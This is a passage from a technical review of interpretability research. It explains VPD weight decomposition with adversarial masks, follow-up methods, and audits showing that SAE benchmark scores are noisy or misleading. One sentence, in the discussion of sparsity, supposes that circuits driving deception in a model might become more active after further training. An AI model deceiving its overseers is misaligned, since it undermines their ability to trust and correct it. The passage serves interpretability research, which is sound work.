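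The average squared error is only 0.01, so SPD's training does little to raise any of these importances. Raising all of them to 1 would remove the error but add 1,200 to the penalty. A researcher who later removed the positive subcomponents, perhaps because they all concerned one topic, would damage the model even though training had labelled them safe to remove.

### Searching for damaging masks

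As in SPD, a mask can take any value from the importance $g$ to 1. A number $r$ between 0 and 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the source, sets where the mask falls in that range. VPD still draws some sources at random, but it trains a second set by gradient ascent to increase the KL divergence between the target model's output and the masked model's. It clips the updated sources to between 0 and 1.

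Suppose the starting sources in the example shift the output by −0.1, which gives a squared error of 0.01. The gradient of this error is −0.002 for the source of every positive subcomponent and +0.002 for the source of every negative one. These gradients are tiny, but they point all 1,200 sources toward the worst mask. One step that moves every source by 0.1 changes the shift from −0.1 to about −1.2. Ten such steps remove all the positive subcomponents and leave all the negative ones intact, which gives the full shift of −6.

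Each ascent step needs a forward and backward pass through the model, so a long search on each batch would be slow. VPD keeps the sources from one batch to the next and updates them three times per training step. In the language model experiment, each subcomponent had a separate source for each of 512 positions in each of the 64 texts in a batch, or about 1.3 billion sources in total. At the learning rate used, a source moves by roughly 0.03 per batch, so it takes dozens of batches to go from 0 to 1. Each batch contains new texts, so this probably favours masks that do damage on many texts.

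VPD trains the subcomponents and the network that predicts their importances to reduce the error that these masks cause. Training can do this by raising the importances, which narrows the range of the masks, or by changing the subcomponents so that removing them causes less error. At each position, VPD applies the masks to a random subset of the weight matrices and uses the original weights in the others.

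The complete loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 D_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac12 D_{\text{rand}} + \lambda\big(P_{\text{imp}} + \tfrac12 P_{\text{freq}}\big) + \frac{\mu}{N}\sum_l \|\Delta^l\|^2$$

$D_{\text{adv}}$ and $D_{\text{rand}}$ are the KL divergences under the adversarial and random masks. The random masks keep training from stalling early on and from worsening performance on ordinary cases to improve it on the worst ones. $P_{\text{imp}}$ is SPD's penalty on the importances, $P_{\text{freq}}$ is a new penalty on how often each subcomponent is important, and the last term keeps a remainder small.

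### The remainder and the importance network

The remainder $\Delta^l$ is the original matrix $W^l$ minus the sum of its subcomponents. It can have any rank, so it could contain a complicated part of the computation that no subcomponent describes. VPD prevents this by fixing the remainder's importance at 0. The masks may then remove any amount of it on any input, and the adversary also controls its source. If the model's output depended on the remainder, removing it would increase the error. Because this error never reaches exactly zero in practice, the loss also penalises the remainder's squared entries.

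SPD's original importance networks each received a single number. VPD replaces them with one eight-layer transformer that predicts all the importances together. It receives, at every position, the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices, 27,648 numbers in total. It can also use later text, which helps because information at one position may matter only if a later position attends to it.

Going by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target model. A network of that size could probably learn to predict text by itself, so it matters more that the importances do not directly determine the masks. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a more specialised architecture would predict importances more accurately.

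### The frequency penalty

A rank-one subcomponent can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed some that seemed to perform one function when their inner activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance penalty does not discourage this, because the penalty for one combined subcomponent is never larger than the total for two separate ones.

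The frequency penalty makes separating them cheaper. If $s_c$ is the sum of subcomponent $c$'s importances (raised to the power $p$) over all $M$ positions in a batch, the penalty is

$$P_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

The table gives the sum before dividing by $M$, for a batch of 1,024 positions where every importance is 0 or 1.

| Subcomponents | Sum of importances | Sum of $s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ |
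|---|---|---|
| One, important at 512 positions | 512 | 4,609 |
| Two, important at 256 different positions each | 512 | 4,099 |
| Two, both important at the same 512 positions | 1,024 | 9,219 |

If the subcomponent combines two mechanisms that the model uses at different positions, splitting it lowers the frequency penalty by 11% and leaves the importance penalty unchanged. If the model always uses both halves together, splitting doubles both penalties, so the frequency penalty encourages splitting only in the first case.

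Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by description length. Storing a subcomponent's numbers at limited precision causes a small error each time the model uses the subcomponent. The more often the model uses it, the more precision the numbers need to keep the total error below a fixed limit, and the required number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. But they chose this formula largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best one.

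During training, the exponent $p$ in both penalties falls steadily from 2 to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to the sum at $p = 2$, but 0.40 at $p = 0.4$. The high exponent makes early training easier to optimise, and the later, lower exponent brings the penalty closer to a count of the important subcomponents.

### A lookup table that fits every input

A decomposition can be sparse, reproduce every training output and add up to the target model's weights, yet explain nothing about the model. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a lookup table with one component for every training input. Each component's weights produce the correct output on its own input, and its importance is 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more component makes the total equal the target model's weights. This is an extreme version of the nine expert networks in the previous section, and it can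 be built without knowing how the target model works.

Suppose the target model has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and the training inputs are 1 and 3. The lookup table has a component of weight 2 for each input and a third component of weight −2, which add up to 2. On the input 1, the first component alone gives the correct output, 2. The other two components have an importance of 0 on this input, so a mask may keep the second and remove the third, which makes the output 4. The lookup table fails the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination. A single component of weight 2, important on both inputs, would meet this requirement.

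This requirement also allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose they explain the model's output on $x_1$ with a set of components $S_1$, and its output on $x_2$ with another set $S_2$. If the requirement holds, then

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

The combined set still works on both inputs, so researchers can combine explanations of single prompts to explain a broader behaviour. In the lookup table, combining the two sets doubles both outputs.

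Random masks would be enough to reject this lookup table, since they cause an expected squared error of 0.67 on the input 1. Adversarial masks are needed when a decomposition's error is large only under unusual combinations of mask values.

### Why the adversary needs limits

An unlimited adversary would also reject decompositions that seem correct. A network in superposition can contain more circuits than neurons, and the circuits that are inactive on a given input still add a little noise to the output. This noise normally does little harm because it mostly cancels. The 1,200 subcomponents in the first example could be such inactive circuits. An adversary that chose masks separately for each input could remove every positive contribution and keep every negative one, so the noise would add up to a large error. Training might then mark all 1,200 as important, although the model is hardly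 using them.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to penalise masks that do damage on many inputs, so their evaluation uses the same source for a subcomponent throughout the batch, which stops the adversary from adapting its masks to each text. A mask that shifts one output by 6 typically shifts another by only about 0.17 if the signs of the 1,200 contributions vary randomly between inputs. If the same 600 subcomponents contribute positively on every input, the mask shifts every output by 6, which reveals a real flaw in the decomposition.

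Training uses separate sources for each text and position, and relies on persistence to limit how closely the sources fit any one text. Bushnaq and colleagues call this efficient but not principled. The decomposition could, for example, trap the sources at values where gradient ascent no longer finds the most damaging masks. The evaluation avoids this problem by starting from new sources on each batch and taking more steps.

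Even the shared version may be too strict for a mechanism made of several rank-one subcomponents. VPD masks each subcomponent separately, but a mechanism that always works as a unit needs only one mask. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, so it can't use the groups to rule out unnecessary mask combinations during training.

How much robustness is enough is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to withstand the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would choose which subcomponents to ablate by topic, and that choice is unlikely to match the noise on many unrelated inputs.

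### Reconstruction of a language model

The main test used the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model from the first section. Of its 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were alive and about 205 were important at each position. Training took 400,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens.

The second layer had 848 living subcomponents and used 19 per position, while the last layer had 3,472 and used 92. The second layer's 768-by-768 query matrix had only 15 living subcomponents.

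The next table shows the model's cross-entropy loss and the pretraining compute recovered under different masks, all without the remainder.

| Masks | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All set to 1 | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
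| Equal to the importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if the importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all masks set to 1, the subcomponents nearly reproduce the original model, so little depends on the remainder. Keeping only the roughly 205 important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. Raising the importance threshold from 0 to 0.1 makes almost no difference, so subcomponents below 0.1 contribute little.

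Unlike Christensen and Smith's method, VPD does not train directly on masks equal to the importances. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding such a loss would make reconstruction under these masks almost perfect, but would not show that the subcomponents captured more of the computation. They consider the results promising compared with the 10% of compute recovered by Gao and colleagues' SAE on GPT-4, since that SAE replaced only one layer. The comparison is loose because the two target models differ greatly in size and may have been trained with different compute efficiency.

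### Robustness to stronger attacks

Bushnaq and colleagues then attacked the trained decomposition with increasing numbers of gradient-ascent steps on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each. The masks could affect each subcomponent only as much as its importance allowed.

| Attack steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

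After 20 steps, the model could still generate text that made some sense. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a KL divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the masked model is much worse than one that guesses at random.

The decomposition fails the strict form of the requirement, because removing supposedly unimportant subcomponents can destroy the model's predictions. Noise on individual inputs is an unlikely explanation, since the whole batch shared the same masks. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, but they suspect that much more than this is possible. One idea is to focus the search on subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the same batch.

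To test whether adversarial training helped, one experiment compared decompositions trained with and without the adversarial loss, but otherwise identically, at different values of $r$. Adversarial training greatly improved the cross-entropy loss when $r$ was small, where the masks removed most of every unimportant subcomponent.

Random training is weak in this case because it almost never produces masks that remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once. The average of 38,912 random sources has a standard deviation of only 0.0015 around 0.5, so about half of the unimportant weight contributions remain on nearly every draw. A researcher who studies only the important subcomponents removes all of these contributions, which is far outside the range seen in random training. The comparison supports adversarial training for this purpose, although it involved only one run with each method.

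A decomposition vulnerable to strong attacks can still support useful edits. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that detected the eyes of emoticons such as ":(" and changed its write vector to promote the letter "o". The model then predicted shocked faces for all emoticons, according to the *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the VPD work took place. The edit had about as few side effects as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning performed better overall.

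### More capacity and different random seeds

If VPD split mechanisms into ever narrower pieces, giving it more subcomponents would increase the number that stay alive. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training decompositions with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents as the main one. As the total rose from about 19,500 to 156,000, the number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed roughly constant.

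These counts are lower than 9,972 because a subcomponent had to be active at least once per million tokens to count as alive, whereas the earlier count required a mean importance above one in a million.

The result fits how the masks work. A subcomponent specialised for one kind of input has an importance of 0 on similar inputs, but a mask can still leave it on for them. If a mechanism were split into several such subcomponents, leaving them on together would make the output too large and increase the reconstruction error.

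The subcomponents found are less consistent across repeated runs. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the main decomposition with five random seeds and matched each read and write vector to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine was 0.52 for read vectors and 0.48 for write vectors, compared with 0.13 for both before training. The average for the complete rank-one matrices was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training.

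The stable count is therefore good evidence against unlimited splitting, but not evidence that VPD has found one correct set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. They also tested for splitting by matching subcomponents between the smallest and largest runs. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. That percentage is less informative than the count because few subcomponents matched closely between runs.

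### Mechanisms that are active almost everywhere

VPD assumes that the model uses each mechanism on only some inputs. In the public discussion of the method, one reader doubted that transformers are sparse enough for this, because many important circuits may be useful on a large share of tokens. Circuits that drive deception, for example, might rarely be active during pretraining but be active much more often after further training. The same reader thought small transformers might still have complete sparse explanations.

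One of the researchers replied that VPD can find mechanisms that are active almost everywhere. In the second layer of the language model, VPD found a query subcomponent that was important at 96.7% of positions and a key subcomponent that was important at 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the previous token and other recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. The pair worked across several attention heads, including the one that a conventional analysis would identify as the previous-token head.

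The researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position. Their importances would always be 1, so training would never ablate them and could therefore mix their weights without affecting the output or the penalties.

Training favors separating a circuit from others even if it is inactive on only a small share of inputs. Suppose two circuits are each active at 90% of positions, independently. If two subcomponents each contain part of both circuits, both subcomponents are important whenever either circuit is active, which is at 99% of positions. Their average importances sum to 1.98. If each subcomponent instead contains only one, different circuit, the total falls to 1.80. The researcher did not know whether VPD could find this better solution in practice.

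### Work on larger models

The published demonstrations reach about 100 million parameters, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The Gemma 2 models, which have public collections of SAEs, are one to three orders of magnitude larger. Goodfire expects VPD will probably need further changes to work at larger scales.

One way to reduce the computation is to decompose only what the model does on selected data. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) does this by treating the remainder differently on two streams of text. On the selected text, the adversary can remove the remainder, so the subcomponents have to be sufficient by themselves. On other text, the remainder stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both streams but not to the remainder. This encourages training to leave in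 the remainder any mechanisms that the model never uses on the selected text.

After checking the method on toy models and two short Python prompts, Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to the same four-layer model, selecting only code in CSS, a language for styling web pages. This decomposition used about 7% of the compute of the full one. It produced 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 active at a time, and had an adversarial KL divergence of 0.45. When they ran the model with only these subcomponents, its outputs on CSS stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tested, including English and Python, the divergence was at least 2.

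Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, using two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model normally completes these with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to either prompt erased that prompt's completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without the second stream, the subcomponents still reproduced the outputs correctly, but removing them caused large side effects elsewhere. Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 on two sentences also had no second stream, so it may have the same problem.

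In a more demanding test, the write vectors of two pairs of subcomponents were swapped and rescaled. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", again with few side effects. Training does not reward subcomponents for supporting such swaps, so this result is good evidence that they reflect how the model stores these completions. But short memorised phrases are an easy case. The method may also keep only one of several mechanisms that can do the same job and leave the others in the remainder.

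In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that VPD scales poorly because much of its training signal comes from the model's final output and must travel back through every later layer. They tested VPD on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model tried to identify which of five text examples came from a different subcomponent. It was right 20% of the time for VPD, no better than chance, and 62% of the time for their method, ASPD. Adding a loss that trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output improved VPD, but VPD still did worse than ASPD.

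ASPD uses a BatchTopK encoder to switch weight components on and off, and trains the same encoder to reconstruct activations. It does not require the components to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, the two constraints that most distinguish VPD from methods that only imitate a layer. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion in the original VPD experiment. VPD's learning rates and importance penalty also usually need extensive tuning for a new model, so VPD's score on Gemma may partly reflect insufficient training or poor settings.

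## How interpretability is scored and how far the scores can be trusted

The comparison of VPD with ASPD relied on a language model's judgement of text examples. Most researchers now score interpretability automatically, because reading thousands of components by hand takes too long. Some scores depend only on when a latent fires, and so only on the SAE's encoder. Others depend on how changing the latent affects the model, and so also on the decoder. A latent can fire on a clear-cut set of texts and still have an unclear effect on the model, so a good score of one kind does not guarantee a good score of the other.

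### Scores based on when latents fire

In automated interpretation, a language model writes a short label for each latent, as in the JumpReLU tests on Gemma 2 9B. In the version Karvonen and colleagues used, a language model judge then receives the label and a set of new texts, some that activate the latent and some that are random, and predicts which ones activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over many latents.

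A high score shows that the label separates activating texts from random ones, but the label can still be too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on golf but is labeled "sport". If the test has 50 texts about golf and 50 random ones, one of which is about tennis, the judge makes one mistake and the score is 0.99.

In intruder detection, the test used to compare VPD with ASPD, a judge picks out the one text that does not activate the same component as the others, without needing a label for the component. A high score means the activating texts have something recognisable in common, even if it is hard to put into words. But an unrelated intruder is easy to spot, so a latent for golf and a latent for all sports could score equally well.

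Sparse probing uses texts that people have labelled for a concept, such as whether the text is in French. Researchers find the $k$ latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the concept, train a linear classifier on those latents alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means a single latent tracks the concept closely.

However, exceptions may barely lower accuracy. The latent that fires on every word starting with E except "elephant" would lose very little. The classifier also sets its own threshold, which can filter out weak firing on unrelated texts. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one may match the concept by luck. Even without an SAE, Karvonen and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.65 by probing entries of Gemma-2-2B's activation vector directly.

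### Scores based on changing latents

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Researchers use the SAE to encode the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", then train a binary mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. They decode the result, put it back into the model, and let it continue the text. If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

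The final RAVEL score averages cause, which measures how often the edit changes the intended fact, and isolation, which measures how well it preserves the other facts. An edit with no effect would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, so a score near 0.5 can mean that the edit did nothing. A high score shows that some set of latents encodes the country and little of the language, but the set may be large and its individual latents may have no clear meaning.

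Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting latents can remove an unwanted clue from a classifier. Researchers train the classifier to recognise a profession on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women, so that it can rely on gender instead. They then set the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data:

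$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\text{accuracy after deletion} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy of an unbiased classifier} - \text{accuracy before}}$$

If the biased classifier scores 60%, deletion raises this to 75%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data scores 90%, the SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. Researchers delete the $N$ latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 4 on average, the TPP score is 0.16.

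A high score on SCR or TPP suggests that a few latents hold most of the information about one concept and little about related ones. Karvonen and colleagues chose to delete latents rather than steer with them because deletion is a stricter test. Steering with a few latents can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many, but deletion removes a concept completely only if researchers have found all of its latents. Both scores measure the effect on a classifier, so they do not show whether the language model itself would behave differently.

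### A control with a shuffled decoder

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the six general quality scores in SAEBench, a benchmark he had helped develop. In one control, he shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent fired on the same texts as before but wrote an unrelated direction. In another, he randomized all the weights and set a threshold that kept L0 at about 125, as in the original SAE.

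| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling made no difference to sparse probing or automated interpretation, because neither uses the decoder. An SAE could therefore score very well on both even if its latents added meaningless vectors to the model's activations. The baseline is also high, since the random SAE reached a probing accuracy of 0.74 without any training.

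RAVEL and SCR scores dropped sharply under both controls. TPP scores dropped too, and Chanin describes this as a clear pass, but the evidence is weaker than that implies because the original SAE's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029 across three runs.

### Repeated runs on one SAE

To measure noise in the scores themselves, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one fixed SAE, a public JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed of the evaluation changed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score over the five runs, the smallest difference between two single-run scores that is reliable at the 95% level is

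$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt2 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt2$ accounts for noise in both scores. The 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The table includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five.

| Score | Mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 |
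| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.345 | 0.039 |

One run each is therefore not enough to distinguish two SAEs that score 0.800 and 0.805 on sae-probes with $k = 5$. For TPP at its standard setting of $N = 10$, the mean score was 0.025 and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.039, so the smallest reliable difference is larger than the mean score.

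The RAVEL score varies much less between runs than the two parts it averages, with a standard deviation of 0.001 compared with 0.019 and 0.018. The parts must therefore move in opposite directions, so a run that changes the intended fact more often also disturbs the other facts more often.

The thresholds come from a single SAE, and the noise varied by up to about a factor of two across the four public SAEs that Chanin tested. The thresholds also don't account for variation from retraining the SAE from a different random start.

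### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 checkpoints. The four were a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL all improved as training went on.

SCR and TPP often got worse as training continued. At $N = 50$ and above, both fell for all four SAEs. At $N = 10$, TPP rose, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The first SAE's SCR fell by about 0.09 in total over the 1.4 billion tokens after warm-up, roughly three times the smallest reliable difference. A researcher who trusted SCR would have stopped training early or kept an almost untrained SAE.

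A score that falls during training may still be accurate, since SAEs could get worse in some respect as they train. For example, a concept might spread over more latents, so deleting a fixed number of them would remove less of it. Karvonen and colleagues suggested that SCR falls as dictionaries grow because of splitting and absorption. Determining whether the SAE got worse or the metric is flawed requires data in which the right answer is known.

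### Known features in synthetic data

Chanin tested the scores on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs and seven values of L0. To measure their true quality, he paired each latent with a feature and averaged the cosines between their directions. He then used rank correlation to check whether each score put the SAEs in the same order as this measure. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

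Sparse probing with 16 latents had correlations of 0.49 to 0.87, depending on whether the task involved a single feature or a combination. It was poor at telling good SAEs apart, because almost all of them had accuracy above 0.99 on single features even though their average cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP at $N = 10$ had a correlation of −0.03. For rare features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, its correlation was 0.42, the opposite of what a quality score should show. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at $N = 10$ but −0.64 at $N = 500$, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at $N = 10$, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A real decline in the SAEs can't easily explain that result, so the falling scores during training look like a fault in SCR.

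The value of 0.65 also depends on how the synthetic features are set up. When Chanin changed how often they fired or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation at $N = 10$ ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each variation included only five trained SAEs, so chance could account for part of the range. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need natural language, so this part of the audit did not cover them.

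Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP. That seems right, but it leaves RAVEL as the only one of the six interpretability scores that would reveal a shuffled decoder.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare small variations of one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of random prefix lengths drawn at each training step, from one to four. He trained each kind from three random starts and calculated 34 scores, counting every value of $k$ or $N$ separately.

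He then divided the variance of each score into three parts: differences between the four kinds, differences between random starts of the same kind, and fluctuations between checkpoints. In simulations of pure noise, the first part exceeded 20% of the total less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores passed that mark:

| Score | Share of variance due to the kind of SAE |
|---|---|
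| Share of latents alive | 78% |
| Cosine between activation and reconstruction | 40% |
| Explained variance | 39% |
| Squared error | 39% |
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 27% |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 25% |
| RAVEL | 25% |

Sparse probing with the original five datasets, automated interpretation, SCR and TPP do not measure interpretability. Among the remaining scores, drawing one prefix length did best on squared error in all three repetitions, but drawing two did best on sae-probes with $k = 5$.

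With only three random starts, the shares are rough estimates. The four kinds may also be almost equally interpretable, so that even a perfect score could not separate them. But many papers report differences of this size as progress. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four clearly different SAEs in the training experiment and only 0.08 for these similar ones, so the choice of score could determine which variant a paper presents as the best.

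### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs need to learn good directions at all to get good scores. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent keeps a random decoder direction throughout training, and the encoder learns as usual.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
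- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when latents fire stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.

The experiments used BatchTopK, JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs trained on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The main comparison, on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, is between an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and whichever handicapped version did best on each score. The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL score).

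These near-ties do not all come from the same handicapped SAE, as the full results show:

| | Ordinary | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing, $k = 1$ | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, $k = 5$ | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder nearly matched the ordinary SAE on single-latent probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE on editing but scored 6 points lower on single-latent probing and almost 13 points lower on five-latent probing.

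The experiment still exposes a serious weakness in the scores. An SAE restricted to nearly random directions gets 0.73 on causal editing, so an ordinary SAE's 0.72 is not evidence that its directions match the features the model uses. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the ordinary SAE's score.

### Why the frozen SAEs do not show that training is useless

The handicapped SAEs also learned a great deal. When the decoder is frozen, the whole encoder can still train, and Chanin's shuffled-decoder control shows that probing and automated interpretation depend only on the encoder. Freezing the encoder is therefore the fairer test for these two scores, and the SAEs with frozen encoders did worse. Their single-latent probing accuracy was 0.64, about what Karvonen and colleagues got from raw activations, and only about 30% of their latents scored above 0.7 on automated interpretation.

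The soft-frozen decoder's directions can still change substantially. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can gain a perpendicular component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with a real feature could therefore reach about 0.6, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any given feature. But a latent can carry useful information about a feature without lining up exactly with it.

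However, when the minimum cosine was raised to 0.95, which limits the new component's length to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had hardly moved. Both results suggest that small adjustments to random directions may account for much of what ordinary SAEs achieve on these scores.

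Ordinary SAEs still did better than the handicapped ones in most comparisons. Across all sites and designs that Korznikov and colleagues repeated with three random starts, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 of causal editing. Some of the ties on causal editing are uninformative because both kinds of SAE scored close to the 0.5 expected from an edit with no effect. On layer 19 of Gemma, for example, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the handicapped ones scored 0.491 to 0.509.

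Scores for single latents may miss what training achieves, because SAEs might represent features with groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues answer this objection by noting that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, and that the best handicapped version trailed by only 3% to 8% even when the classifier used five latents. That result does not show whether the objection holds for features spread over dozens of latents.

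Chanin cites the experiment as complementary to his audit, and his own random SAE helps to interpret it. With all its weights left random, that SAE scored well below the original on all six measures. The scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but they are much worse at distinguishing an SAE that has learned good directions from one that uses poor ones well. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the three handicapped versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each score.

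### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

Even an accurate interpretability score might not predict whether an SAE is useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations to bring a concept into its answers. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three language models, five designs and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820.

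Each SAE received an automated interpretation score and a steering score. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The answer's final score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the final score 0.

Wang and colleagues then compared the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable of two SAEs would be the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

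The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520, tau was −0.22, which is not distinguishable from zero with 15 SAEs. Across SAE designs, tau ranged from −0.20 for gated SAEs to 0.42 for JumpReLU SAEs.

Given the shuffled-decoder control, one would expect only a weak link between automated interpretation scores and steering scores, because automated interpretation depends on when a latent fires, while steering uses only its decoder direction. Noise in either score would weaken the link further.

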